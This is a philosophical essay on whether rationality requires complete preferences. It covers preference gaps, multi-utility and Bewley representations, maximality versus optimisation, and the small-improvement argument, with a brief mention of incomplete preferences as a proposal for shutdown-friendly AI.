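# Whether Rationality Requires Complete Preferences

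## What completeness says and how a preference gap differs from indifference

Completeness is one of the basic assumptions of decision theory, the study of how an agent's beliefs, preferences and choices ought to fit together. An agent satisfies it if, for any two options, she either prefers one to the other or is indifferent between them. People facing some ordinary choices seem to violate it. The philosopher Joseph Raz, whose example appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, imagined a person who could succeed either as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better than the other. They don't seem equally good either, because a slightly improved legal career would then have to be better than the musical one, and it doesn't seem to be. If her preferences follow these judgements, she has not ranked the two careers at all. Philosophers and economists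 disagree about whether a rational person can leave options unranked.

Raz was writing about the value of the two careers, whereas completeness concerns the attitudes of the person choosing. As most philosophers use the term, to prefer X to Y is to take X to be more desirable or more worth choosing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) contrasts this with a view popular among economists, on which preferences are just choices or dispositions to choose. On that view, completeness is almost guaranteed, since the person has to do something. The discussion below uses the philosophers' sense, in which a preference is distinct from a choice and helps to explain it.

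### Four ways for two options to stand

The usual starting point is weak preference, written X ≽ Y and read "X is at least as preferred as Y". For any pair, X ≽ Y may hold or fail, and so may Y ≽ X, which gives four cases.

- Strict preference for X, written X ≻ Y: X ≽ Y holds and Y ≽ X does not.
- Strict preference for Y, written Y ≻ X: Y ≽ X holds and X ≽ Y does not.
- Indifference, written X ∼ Y: both hold.
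- A preference gap, written X ∥ Y: neither holds.

Completeness is the condition that, for any options X and Y, X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X. It excludes only the case in which neither holds, so the agent prefers X, prefers Y, or is indifferent between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) states the condition in this second form.

Completeness applies to any two options, so a single unranked pair violates it, however orderly the agent's other preferences are. The axiom's plausibility therefore depends on what the options include. It is fairly easy to accept that someone must rank every pair of investment portfolios, but much less obvious that they must rank every pair of possible states of the world.

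The definition of a gap doesn't explain why neither ranking holds. The person may not have thought about the options long enough, and reflection might lead her to one particular ranking. There may instead be several ways to fill the gap, with nothing in her present attitudes to favour any of them. Or she may be unable to weigh the considerations against each other however long she thinks. Part of the dispute is whether all of these are genuine gaps, or whether in some cases she just doesn't know a ranking she already has.

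### The sweetening test

Indifference and a preference gap look alike from the outside, because in both cases the agent has no strict preference and might reasonably toss a coin. The difference appears when one option changes slightly.

A sweetening of an option is a version that is slightly better in one respect the agent cares about and otherwise the same; a souring is slightly worse in one such respect. Suppose someone is indifferent between two envelopes, each holding ten dollars. If the first gains a dollar, she will prefer it. For an agent with transitive preferences (if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z), even a tiny sweetening turns indifference into preference. To prove this, let A ∼ B, and let A+ be a sweetening of A, so that A+ ≻ A. Since A+ ≽ A and A ≽ B, transitivity gives A+ ≽ B. If B ≽ A+ also held, then A ≽ B would give A ≽ A+, which contradicts A+ ≻ A. So A+ ≻ B.

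No such proof works for a gap. If A ∥ B, neither option is weakly preferred to the other, so transitivity cannot be used to rank A+ above B, and A+ ∥ B may also hold. For example, the person choosing between law and music might still have no preference if the legal salary were one dollar higher. The small-improvement argument, the best-known argument for the existence of gaps, relies on this pattern.

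Given transitivity, one sweetening that fails to produce a preference is enough to rule out indifference. But one that does produce a preference settles very little, because it may have been large enough to overcome a preference gap. The test establishes indifference only if every sweetening, however small, produces a preference.

The statistician Leonard Savage proposed a test for indifference in *Foundations of Statistics* (1972), first published in 1954. If a person is indifferent between two acts, adding an arbitrarily small bonus to either one should lead the person to choose it. Savage was not fully satisfied with this test, since the tester must already know what counts as a small bonus for that person. Asking people to introspect seemed worse to him, because he thought decisions should, at least in principle, settle whether a person has a preference or is indifferent.

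One can also ask whether the distinction has any content apart from the test. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, points out that if we took an agent with complete preferences and relabelled every case of indifference as a gap, the resulting agent would be practically the same. He therefore makes insensitivity part of the definition, so that there is a gap between two options only if at least one of them can be soured somewhat without closing the gap. A supposed gap that closed at the slightest souring of either option could be treated as indifference. This stipulation is sensible because it confines the argument to cases where completeness makes a difference.

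### A numerical example

Suppose a person cares about two things in a career, love of the work and money, and can score each career on both. She has no precise rate for trading one against the other. Love may have a weight of 0.4 and money 0.6, or the reverse, and she ranks one career at least as high as another only if its weighted score is at least as high under both weightings. Let A be the legal career, A+ the same career with slightly better pay, and B the musical career.

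| Career | Love | Money | Score with love at 0.4 | Score with love at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| A+ | 0 | 11 | 6.6 | 4.4 |
| B | 10 | 0 | 4 | 6 |

A+ beats A on both weightings, so A+ ≻ A. But A beats B on the first weighting and loses on the second, so A ∥ B. A+ also beats B on the first weighting, by 6.6 to 4, and loses on the second, by 4.4 to 6, so A+ ∥ B. The extra unit of money improves the legal career without making it preferred to music.

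A large enough raise would make her prefer the legal career. With love weighted at 0.6, the legal career needs 15 units of money to match the musical career's score of 6. At 15 units it is well ahead on the other weighting, so she prefers it. If the money falls to about 6.7 units, the legal career no longer beats music on either weighting, and she prefers music. Between those figures she has a preference gap. If she gave love and money a weight of 0.5 each, A and B would both score 5 and she would be indifferent, but one more unit of money would raise the legal career's score to 5.5 and she would prefer it. Indifference therefore occurs at a single point on the money scale, while the gap spans more than eight units.

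Her preferences are neither confused nor circular. She has two clear rankings of careers and strictly prefers one career to another only when neither ranking places it lower. Theorists call this a multi-utility representation, a model in which one option is at least as preferred as another only if every utility function in a set assigns it at least as high a utility.

### What is lost without completeness

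Completeness has its standing in decision theory largely because of a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns preferences over lotteries, which are options that yield various outcomes with known probabilities. The theorem has four axioms:

- Completeness: for any lotteries X and Y, X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X.
- Transitivity: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
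- Continuity: if X ≻ Y and Y ≻ Z, the agent prefers some gamble between X and Z to Y, and prefers Y to some other gamble between X and Z.
- Independence: X ≽ Y exactly when a gamble offering X with some positive probability, and Z otherwise, is at least as preferred as the same gamble with Y in place of X.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some function u assigns a number to each outcome so that X ≽ Y exactly when the expected utility of X is at least that of Y. The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. The function u is unique except for the choice of a zero point and a unit.

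Without completeness there is no such function, because utilities are real numbers, and of any two real numbers one is at least as great as the other. A single utility function therefore ranks every pair of options. In the career example, it would have to give A+ a higher number than A, and B's number could equal at most one of the two. So the function would imply a strict preference between B and at least one of the legal careers, and she has no such preference.

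The same failure appears in measuring utility. The standard method is to find a lottery that the agent regards as equal to a sure thing. In an example from the encyclopedia's *Decision Theory* entry, someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam as places for a holiday. If she is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok's utility is 3/4 on a scale running from Amsterdam at 0 to Cardiff at 1. For the musical career, we can use a lottery between a career that scores (0, 0) for love and money and one that scores (0, 20). If love has a weight of 0.4, the lottery equals music when the chance of the better career is 1/3. If love has a weight of 0.6, that chance must be 3/4. Between those chances she has a preference gap, and she is not indifferent at any chance, so the method gives a range for music's utility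 instead of the single number the theorem requires.

How much this loss matters depends on what the number was for. An agent with gaps can still have a set of utility functions, as in the example, and economists have since proved representation theorems for such agents. But the picture of a rational agent as someone who maximises one quantity no longer holds.

### Choosing when there are gaps

An agent with no single quantity to maximise needs some other rule for choosing. The most common is maximality, which permits an option if she strictly prefers no other available option to it. The economist Amartya Sen distinguished this from optimisation, which requires the chosen option to be at least as preferred as every alternative. The two rules are equivalent when preferences are complete, because an option that nothing beats is then at least as preferred as everything else. They can differ when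 preferences have gaps. Offered only A and B, the person in the example has no optimal choice, because neither career is at least as preferred as the other, but maximality permits both. Offered A, A+ and B, she may choose A+ or B, but not A, because she prefers A+ to it.

Some theorists favor a stricter rule than maximality. Suppose she could also become a music teacher, a career that scores (4.5, 4.5) for love and money and so gets 4.5 on either weighting. She strictly prefers neither law nor music to teaching, so maximality permits it. The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed that an option is admissible only if it is best on at least one of the agent's ways of evaluating the options. His rule excludes teaching, because law is best on one weighting and music on the other. If she is willing to toss a fair coin between law and music, maximality excludes teaching too, because the gamble has an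 expected score of 5 on both weightings.

Both rules compare the options available at one time. Over a series of choices, someone following maximality could switch from A+ to B and then from B to A. Critics of preference gaps have used this possibility to construct money pumps, in which an agent pays for what she could have kept for free.

### Three claims about completeness

Three claims are easy to confuse: that people have complete preferences, that rational agents must have them, and that advanced AI systems will have them. Evidence for or against one often has little bearing on the others.

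The claim about people is empirical, and it looks false. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) draws on work by the psychologist Amos Tversky and colleagues, who compared two ways of eliciting preferences between options that differ on two criteria. In one, people choose between x and y. In the other, they see both of x's scores but only the first of y's, and state what second score would make them indifferent. Someone with a single complete ranking should answer consistently. If she says that y would need a higher second score than it has, she should choose x. But the two procedures produced systematically different answers. This is evidence against the idea that people have a settled ranking that they consult when asked, though it does not show that every mismatch reflects a preference gap. Some mismatches could be mistakes, or could come from complete rankings that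 change with the wording of the question.

Even conclusive evidence that people have preference gaps would not refute the second claim, that rationality requires completeness. Savage distinguished an empirical from a normative reading of the axioms and compared them to logic, which nobody considers wrong just because people make logical mistakes. His main use for the axioms was "to police my own decisions for consistency". A defender of completeness can likewise grant that gaps are ubiquitous and call them lapses. Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2014), in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, also observe that gaps are ubiquitous in ordinary life and that standard treatments count agents with gaps as irrational, but they conclude that there is a good case for revising the theory. Some economists already separate completeness from rationality. *Best Complete Approximations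 of Preference Relations* (2023) associates rationality with transitivity and completeness with decisiveness, so a rational individual may still be indecisive.

The claim about AI is a prediction. A proof that rationality requires completeness would not establish it, because one would also need a reason to expect that training, or a system's own changes to itself, would remove any gaps in its preferences. The prediction does not need such a proof either, since a designer could build a program that ranks all its options by a single score, and that program would satisfy completeness whether or not rationality demands it. Whether designers should want completeness is a separate question. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats incompleteness as something a safe system needs, with particular attention to machines that let people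 shut them down. That proposal is useful only if a capable system can have gaps and keep them.

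## Early doubts about the axiom and utility theory without it

The theorists who made completeness a standard axiom did not all think that rationality requires it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern, whose 1944 theorem depends on it, conceded that one may doubt whether a person can always decide which of two alternatives he prefers. They thought it might be more realistic to allow for someone who can neither say which he prefers nor call the two equally desirable. They also saw that a mathematical theory could drop the axiom if it represented utility as a list of numbers instead of a single number. But they expected that theory to be more complicated and less satisfactory, so they kept completeness as a simplifying idealisation and left the alternative for others to develop.

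Savage also found the alternative tempting. If some pairs of acts were incomparable, the theory could represent feelings of indecision that people are reluctant to call indifference. He guessed, though, that the idea would prove "a blind alley", taking away much of the theory's power and adding little realism, and he said that only an enthusiastic exploration could really help answer the question. This was a prediction about the theory's usefulness, whereas he defended transitivity by appealing to his own experience. When he noticed that he preferred f to g, g to h and h to f, he felt much the same discomfort as when he found a contradiction in his beliefs, and he easily reversed one of the preferences. He reported no similar discomfort about pairs he could not rank. The philosopher Yang Liu takes up Savage's remark and defends the option he set aside, arguing that someone who lacks good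 statistical information about the events on which her acts depend may rationally suspend preference between them.

Also in 1954, the statistician Herman Chernoff stated conditions on which options a rational person may choose from each menu. Under the condition now named after him, an acceptable option stays acceptable when other options are removed from the menu. Someone who follows maximality satisfies this however many gaps her preferences have, because if she prefers nothing on the larger menu to an option, she prefers nothing on the smaller one to it. But she does violate a further condition, which Sen later studied: if two options are both acceptable on a menu, adding options should leave both acceptable or neither. In the career example, adding the better-paid legal job rules out law but not music. Deriving completeness from consistency across menus therefore requires this further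 condition, which a defender of gaps has an obvious reason to reject.

The mathematician Robert Aumann (1962) questioned the axiom more directly in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, and developed a theory that does not use it. He called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms. He thought that the others also describe real people inaccurately, but that completeness is hard to accept even as a norm. Some comparisons involve situations that a person will never face, and others are too complex for her to trust her judgement. In one of his examples, someone prefers a cup of cocoa to a lottery with a 75% chance of coffee and a 25% chance of tea, and prefers the lottery to cocoa if those chances are swapped. But she isn't willing to name the exact odds at which she would be indifferent. Aumann asked whether it is rational to force a decision in such cases.

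He left that as a question. The hypothetical and complex comparisons may show only that working out a ranking is sometimes not worth the trouble. The cocoa case is harder to explain this way, since the drinks are familiar and the lottery is simple. An opponent could still say that the person choosing has a break-even point but doesn't know where it is.

### Aumann's one-way utility

In the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, an agent prefers X to Y exactly when X has the higher expected utility. Aumann showed that under suitable conditions half of this survives without completeness. If an agent's preferences over lotteries are transitive and satisfy independence and a continuity condition, there is a function u such that

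X ≻ Y implies u(X) > u(Y),

where u(X) is still the expected utility of X. The reverse implication fails, because u ranks every pair and she does not.

The cocoa drinker illustrates both points. Give coffee a utility of 0 and tea a utility of 1, so that the expected utility of a lottery between them is just the chance of tea. Suppose she prefers cocoa to the lottery when that chance is below 0.4, prefers the lottery when it is above 0.6, and has a preference gap in between. If cocoa has a utility of 0.5, then whenever she prefers one option to another, the one she prefers has the higher expected utility. But a lottery with a 55% chance of tea also has a higher expected utility than cocoa, and she does not prefer it. Utilities of 0.45 or 0.58 for cocoa would fit her preferences equally well, so cocoa's utility can vary even after we have fixed the zero point and the unit.

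A one-way utility function is still useful for making decisions. If an option has the highest u on a menu, the agent prefers nothing else on the menu to it, because anything she preferred would have a higher u. She can therefore maximise any such function and always choose an option that maximality permits. Her preferences have coherent extendibility, so she could fill in the gaps to get a complete ranking that obeys the other axioms, but it does not follow that she should. The cocoa drinker could adopt 0.5 as a rule for ordering drinks and still have no preference between cocoa and the 55% lottery.

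Aumann (1964) published a correction to the paper, reporting that Theorem B was false as stated. The theorem holds if a finite number of linear functions define the preferences, or if a stronger continuity assumption replaces the original one. Aumann published another corrigendum in 2019. These corrections matter more to the theory's scope than to the dispute about completeness, because neither continuity nor the number of functions has much to do with whether a rational person may have incomplete preferences.

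### A set of utility functions

A single function loses information, because nobody can tell from u alone which of its rankings are the agent's own. The remedy is to keep all the functions that respect her preferences, in a multi-utility representation like the pair of weightings in the career example. The economists Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, in *Expected Utility Without the Completeness Axiom*, published in 2004, proved that this always works under the standard axioms. If preferences over lotteries satisfy transitivity, independence and continuity, with or without completeness, there is a set U of utility functions such that, for any lotteries p and q,

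p ≽ q if and only if Σ p(x)u(x) ≥ Σ q(x)u(x) for every u in U.

Here p(x) is the probability that lottery p gives to prize x, and each sum runs over all the prizes. The theorem covers any finite set of prizes and some infinite ones, such as all amounts of money between two limits. So anyone whose preferences satisfy the other axioms can be modelled this way, no matter why her preferences are incomplete.

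For the cocoa drinker, U can consist of just two functions, one giving cocoa 0.4 and the other giving it 0.6.

| Lottery | Expected utility if cocoa is 0.4 | Expected utility if cocoa is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| P: 25% tea, 75% coffee | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Q: 50% cocoa, 50% coffee | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| R: 50% cocoa, 45% coffee, 5% tea | 0.25 | 0.35 |

P scores higher than Q on the first function and lower on the second, so she has a gap between them. R scores 0.05 higher than Q on both, so she prefers R. This is the right result, because R differs from Q only in replacing a small chance of coffee with a chance of tea, which she likes better. Giving each lottery a range of values would not have produced this result. Q's range runs from 0.20 to 0.30 and R's from 0.25 to 0.35, and because these overlap, she would seem to have a gap if we looked only at the ranges. With the set of functions, we compare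 Q and R under one value for cocoa at a time, so the cocoa adds the same amount to both lotteries and cancels.

Adding a third function that gives cocoa 0.5 would not change the preferences that U represents, since 0.5 is the average of 0.4 and 0.6 and any comparison that holds on both original functions also holds on their average. So U is not unique. Dubra and colleagues show that it is unique in a weaker sense: two sets represent the same preferences only if they generate the same functions through rescaling, adding constants, averaging and taking limits.

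Geometry explains why Aumann's single function and this larger set both exist. A change in a lottery might move five points of probability from coffee to tea. By independence, whether a change is an improvement does not depend on the starting lottery. Half of an improvement is also an improvement, and so is the sum of two. If we draw changes as arrows from a common point, the improvements therefore fill a cone. A utility function corresponds to a flat boundary through the tip of the cone, with every improvement on one side. If preferences are complete, the cone fills that whole side and only one boundary fits, but gaps in preferences make the cone narrower, so the boundary can tilt. Aumann's function corresponds to one of these possible boundaries. The multi-utility representation uses enough of them to recover the cone exactly.

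The same formula describes a committee that ranks one proposal above another only when no member objects. Each function in U belongs to a different member, and the committee can leave two proposals unranked even when no member is undecided between them. Hill (2018) mentions such groups as a setting in which incomplete preferences arise naturally.

Some of the theorem's implications are less comfortable. The person choosing a career prefers a coin toss between law and music to teaching, even though she prefers neither law nor music to teaching. The same is true of any gamble between the two that gives law a chance between 1/4 and 3/4. Critics of preference gaps have used this implication to argue against them.

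### Bewley's model of unknown probabilities

The cocoa drinker knows all the probabilities but is unsure how to value a prize. A person can also be unsure how likely the prizes are, even when she knows how she values them. Savage listed this second kind of uncertainty among the difficulties he could not answer to his satisfaction. His axioms imply that he could determine his probability that the next president would be a Democrat as precisely as he liked, but he admitted that he could do so only roughly. A note in the later edition of his book mentions a set of probability measures as a tempting way to represent such uncertainty.

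The economist Truman Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, a paper he first circulated in 1986, built a theory of choice on such a set. The name refers to the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished risk, where the probabilities are known, from uncertainty, where they are not. Bewley dropped completeness from a standard version of Savage's theory and obtained a set Π of probability distributions with a single utility function. The agent prefers one act to another exactly when

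E_π[x] > E_π[y] for every π in Π,

where x and y are the utilities that the two acts yield in each possible state of the world, and E_π is the expected value under π. His proof uses the same kind of cone as above, with probability distributions in place of utility functions as the boundaries. He kept completeness for lotteries with known probabilities, so every gap in this model comes from unknown ones.

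Suppose a ticket pays $100 if a new drug passes its trial, and a person's probabilities for that event run from 0.3 to 0.6. If we assume that utility is proportional to money for stakes this small, the ticket's expected value is anywhere from $30 to $60. She prefers the ticket to any sum below $30 and prefers any sum above $60 to the ticket. For sums in between, she neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent, and raising an offer from $45 to $46 doesn't change that.

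Her preferences alone do not determine whether she will trade at $45. Bewley therefore added an assumption he called inertia, that a person stays with the status quo unless she prefers the alternative. If she has no ticket, she will buy one only for less than $30. If she owns one, she will sell it only for more than $60. Two people with identical beliefs and values can therefore both refuse to trade at $45, one keeping her ticket and the other keeping her money.

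Under the standard theory, two people who assign different probabilities to an event should be willing to bet with each other. It had puzzled Bewley that people disagree constantly yet seldom bet. His model fits this observation because it requires more than a difference of opinion for a bet. If a second person's probabilities for the drug run from 0.5 to 0.8, he will pay at most $50 for a ticket, and the first person won't issue one for less than $60. He would buy one from her only if his lowest probability were above her highest.

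One could explain some of this caution without gaps in preferences. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule that also uses a set of probabilities but values each act by its lowest expected value. The rule ranks every pair of acts, so it satisfies completeness. Under this rule, the ticket owner values her ticket at $30 and will sell it for $31. In Bewley's model she will keep it, because on her higher probabilities it is worth more than $31. Bewley points out that Daniel Ellsberg's experiments, in which people avoided bets with vague probabilities, fit the lowest-value rule but cannot test his own theory, which makes no prediction about those choices. Avoiding vague bets is therefore poor evidence of gaps. Better evidence would be people with similar beliefs who refuse trades in both directions, though one would still have to rule out other explanations, such as a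 suspicion that the other party knows more.

### How far the status quo rule goes

Bewley also used inertia to answer the standard objection to gaps in preferences, that they leave a person open to a money pump. Suppose the ticket's owner sells it for $45 and then buys it back for $55. Neither trade goes against her preferences, but she ends up with the ticket and $10 less. If she has inertia and the offers come as surprises, she refuses the first trade. If she foresees the offers, she can plan for the whole sequence, and ending with the ticket and $10 less is worse under every probability than keeping the ticket.

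He described inertia as an extra assumption that is consistent with rationality, and did not claim that rationality requires it. A rational person with gaps in her preferences might therefore lack inertia and need some other protection against surprise offers. Inertia can also leave a person worse off, as one of his examples shows. A person will earn 3 units of income in a bad state and 5 in a good one, and her probabilities for the bad state run from 1/6 to 1/3. She can borrow against this income now. There is a small chance that someone will offer her insurance later, but she ignores this chance and borrows 2 units, which is an acceptable plan if no insurance is coming. If the offer arrives, buying would not be better on all her probabilities, so she stays with her plan and declines. Yet borrowing slightly more at the start, and insuring if she could, would have raised her expected utility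 on every probability in her set.

The mistake here was in the planning, and Bewley replied that nobody can foresee and plan for every possible offer. A sensible person with limited foresight might well keep to her plans unless she sees a clear improvement. That seems a reasonable defence of inertia as a habit, but he admitted that allowing for limited foresight makes the idea of rational behaviour ambiguous.

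### Whether a workable theory is a rational one

Savage's forecast of a blind alley was too pessimistic. Expected utility theory can allow incomplete preferences by using a set of utility functions, a set of probabilities, or both, in place of a single one of each. The statisticians and philosophers Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (1995), in *A Representation of Partially Ordered Preferences*, represented incomplete preferences by a set of expected utilities and, under two further axioms, by a set of pairs, each containing a probability and a utility function. *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (2012) separates indecisiveness in beliefs, which Bewley's model captures, from indecisiveness in tastes, for which it gives its own axioms.

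Savage was right that utility theory would lose some power without the axiom. Bewley said that in his theory one cannot predict decisions from knowledge of preferences, but can only identify which decisions no alternative would beat and which improve on the status quo. He speculated that the looser theory might explain things that are hard to explain with the standard one, such as missing insurance markets and rigid wages. Whether dropping the axiom is worthwhile depends on what one wants from the theory. An economist forecasting trades loses more than a person who only wants to know which of her choices would go against her own preferences.

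These representation theorems don't settle whether incomplete preferences are rational. A representation theorem describes the form of preferences that satisfy certain axioms, and theorists have proved such theorems for preferences that many of them regard as irrational. For example, Gilboa and Schmeidler's lowest-value rule has its own axioms and a neat formula, but it violates independence. If a neat formula were enough to make preferences rational, that violation would be rational too. The theorems do remove one reason for insisting on completeness, the fear that nothing usable would remain without it.

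Bewley argued separately that gaps in preferences are rational. He took a rational person to be someone who does the best she can, using reason and the information she has, to further her own interests and values. This does not require all her behaviour to serve some preference. Her choices should follow the preferences she has, but where she has none, they cannot violate any. So incompleteness only limits which choices this standard covers. He concluded that completeness seems to have no normative justification when probabilities are unknown.

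This standard, however, takes a person's preferences as given, so someone with no preferences could never fail it. Bewley accepted a version of this consequence. He remarked that someone who has no objectives counts as rational and as irrational, in the way that every claim holds trivially of the members of an empty set. A defender of completeness can therefore agree that the undecided person breaks no rule about pursuing her aims, but still hold that she should have formed a preference between law and music. Answering this objection requires a reason, based on the two careers themselves, to think that she need not prefer either one.

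## The view that conflicting values make gaps reasonable

Raz's reason is that the two careers are good in different ways. Law might give a person money and influence, while music might give her work she loves, and there may be no common measure of how much of one makes up for the loss of the other. If there is no such measure, her failure to rank the careers isn't an oversight, because she has seen what each one offers and more thought would not reveal a ranking.

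The lack of a common unit does not produce a gap by itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who finds oatmeal clearly better than cereal for breakfast but cannot say how much better. A gap can arise when each option is better in some way that matters and nothing settles how to weigh those advantages. The philosopher Donald Regan denied that this ever happens. He held that if we describe any two things in enough detail, either one is better or their values are exactly equal. For the careers, this implies that at some particular salary law is exactly as good as music, and that a cent more makes law better. Someone who has thought hard and cannot find that salary has some reason to doubt that it exists, although it might instead be unknowable or vague.

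Raz thought that some goods depend on our not ranking them. Suppose someone offers a woman a large sum to leave her husband for a month, and she is indignant. Raz explained her indignation by arguing that a person who puts companionship and money on one scale is not capable of certain relationships. He denied that she simply ranks companionship above money, because that would imply that anyone who gives up companionship for money acts against reason, which he did not believe. The philosopher Ruth Chang has objected that his account makes incommensurability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in. The example also doesn't extend easily to careers, since a clarinettist can compare music with law and still be a clarinettist. But if Raz is right about marriage, a rule requiring everyone to rank every pair of options would deprive some people of something they value.

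### Choosing before the conflict is over

A person who cannot rank the careers may still face an application deadline. In *Hard Choices* (1986), Levi argued that people must often choose without having balanced their values into a single ranking. Under his rule, she may choose any option that is best on at least one ranking she has not ruled out. Taking the legal job doesn't show that she has decided money matters more, and she may face the same conflict again next year. His view differs slightly from Raz's. Raz thought neither career was better, whereas Levi thought she may still act on either ranking.

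Levi's rule excludes the mediocre teaching career from the earlier example, but it can also seem to exclude good compromises. Suppose a job in music publishing scores 5.9 on both weightings, while law scores 6 on one and music scores 6 on the other. If only those two weightings count, the rule forbids publishing, which seems too strict. If intermediate weightings also count, the rule permits publishing, because at equal weights it scores 5.9 while law and music score 5 each. The rule's plausibility therefore depends on which weightings the person regards as open.

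In *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, Sen (1997) also discusses the problem of having to choose before one has finished judging, which he calls "decisional inescapability". His answer is maximality, which requires only that no available option is preferred to the one chosen. The career example shows why this is attractive. Besides choosing law or music, she can let the deadline pass and get neither, which she likes less than either career. Optimisation requires a best option, and she has none, so it rules out all three choices, even though letting the deadline pass is the only clear mistake. Maximality rules out only that mistake and permits either career.

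Regan thought that a choice of this kind would be unintelligible to the person making it. On this view, if she has no more reason to take up law than music, taking up either one is something that happens to her, not really something she does. Raz (1999), in *Incommensurability and agency*, contrasts two conceptions of human agency. On the rationalist conception, a person typically does what she thinks the strongest reason supports. On the classical conception, which he favours, reasons make several options eligible and she exercises her will in choosing among them. *Beyond Rationalism* identifies a drawback of the classical conception, which is that her view of her reasons does not fully explain what she does. That drawback seems acceptable. Her reasons explain why she took up law, though not why she took up law rather than music. The same is true of a shopper who takes one of two identical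 tins of soup, and nobody doubts that picking up the tin is something the shopper does.

### The small-improvement argument

So far the case rests on a description of the careers that Regan would dispute. The small-improvement argument tries to do better, by starting from particular preferences that a reasonable person might have. In the notation used above, with A for the legal career, A+ for the same career with slightly better pay and B for music, it has four premises:

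1. She does not prefer A to B, or B to A.
2. She prefers A+ to A.
3. She does not prefer A+ to B.
4. If she prefers A+ to A and is indifferent between A and B, then she prefers A+ to B.

Premises 2, 3 and 4 imply that she is not indifferent between A and B. Together with premise 1, this means she has a preference gap. In Ronald de Sousa's 1974 version, a woman has no preference between her virtue and $1,000, and still has none when the offer rises to $1,500. The argument shows that rationality permits gaps only if a rational person can satisfy the first three premises together and rationality requires the fourth.

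Regan challenged the first of these conditions, suggesting that perhaps a careful person can conclude only that she doesn't know how such careers compare. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, answers with a case that ignorance doesn't plausibly explain. Someone tastes a sharp, pungent coffee and a soothing jasmine tea, and neither tastes better to her. A slightly more fragrant jasmine tastes better than the first tea, but not better than the coffee. She has all the relevant information, and she is the authority on what tastes better to her. When another philosopher suggested that her memory of the coffee might fade before she tasted the tea, Chang replied that the example could use two dresses hanging side by side instead. Completeness covers every pair, so one genuine gap between drinks violates it, even if a sceptic insists that careers are different.

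Chang also gives a version of the argument that does not depend on anyone's verdict about a particular pair. It assumes only that for some very different careers, adding a dollar to the salary cannot turn the worse career into the better one. A legal career with a low enough salary is worse than a career in music, and adding a dollar at a time eventually makes it better. If every legal career along the way were either worse or better than music, a single dollar would make the switch, which the assumption rules out. So some legal career along the way is neither worse nor better. It cannot be equally good either, because then fifty cents more would make it better and fifty cents less would make it worse, and those two careers are only a dollar apart. This reasoning looks similar to the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to matter, and those who explain gaps as vagueness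 emphasize the similarity.

### How much transitivity the argument needs

Premise 4 follows from transitivity but is weaker. It is an instance of PI-transitivity, which says that if someone prefers X to Y and is indifferent between Y and Z, then she prefers X to Z. In *Small amendment arguments*, Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2024) prove that the argument is valid for a given trio of options exactly when her preferences over that trio satisfy this condition. They also show that the argument can make an option slightly worse instead of improving it, if someone who is indifferent between X and Y, and prefers Y to Z, must prefer X to Z.

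A change that makes an option neither better nor worse can also show that a lack of preference is not indifference. In their example, a music lover has no preference between a 1966 performance of *Tristan und Isolde* and the first of two Bob Dylan concerts in Amsterdam. She is indifferent between the two Dylan concerts, yet she prefers the second to the opera. If indifference is transitive, she cannot be indifferent between the first concert and the opera.

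They then ask what follows from a weaker condition called Suzumura consistency, after the economist Kotaro Suzumura. It says that if a chain of options runs from X to Y, with each at least as preferred as the next, then the person does not strictly prefer Y to X. Under this condition, the first three premises still guarantee a gap somewhere among A, A+ and B, but not necessarily between A and B. She might be indifferent between A and B and have a gap between A+ and B instead, in which case her preferences would still be incomplete.

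However, the first three premises do not imply a gap on their own. Van Hees and colleagues point out that these premises also fit a complete ranking with no cycles of strict preference. The table shows three ways to fill in her attitudes, and in all three she prefers A+ to A.

| A and B | A+ and B | What fails |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | Gap | Completeness |
| Indifference | Gap | Completeness and transitivity |
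| Indifference | Indifference | Transitivity |

A person who follows maximality may make the same choices in all three cases. In the last case, A+ and B are also optimal when all three careers are on offer, so she could choose either one even if she followed optimisation.

Van Hees and colleagues conclude that small-improvement cases do not establish incompleteness. They add that any problem for rational choice here may lie with the complete ranking. That ranking violates Suzumura consistency because it contains a loop, in which a person prefers A+ to A but is indifferent between A and B and between B and A+. The ranking with two gaps has no such loop. They think this protects a person with gaps from money pumps, although critics of gaps have devised money pumps that do not need a loop.

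### Running the argument in reverse

In *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, Raleigh objects that the same judgements fit either a failure of completeness or a failure of transitivity, so it is unclear why anyone should give up completeness. If we keep the first three premises and replace the fourth with completeness, it follows that the agent is indifferent between A and B. Since she prefers A+ to A but does not prefer A+ to B, PI-transitivity fails. Both arguments are valid and start from the same case, which shows only that one cannot accept the three judgements, completeness and PI-transitivity together. An orthodox decision theorist can keep both axioms and say that no fully rational person would have those preferences.

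Some versions of the small-improvement argument appear to avoid transitivity. One assumes that A and B are equally desirable, substitutes one for the other in the comparison with A+, and derives a contradiction. Raleigh replies that this substitution is legitimate only if equally desirable options can replace each other in every comparison, and that this principle implies PI-transitivity. He also doesn't think the usual money pumps for transitivity settle which axiom to keep, since they assume completeness. He has a weak intuition that transitivity is more central than completeness to our ordinary notion of rational choice, but he denies that the small-improvement argument supports this intuition.

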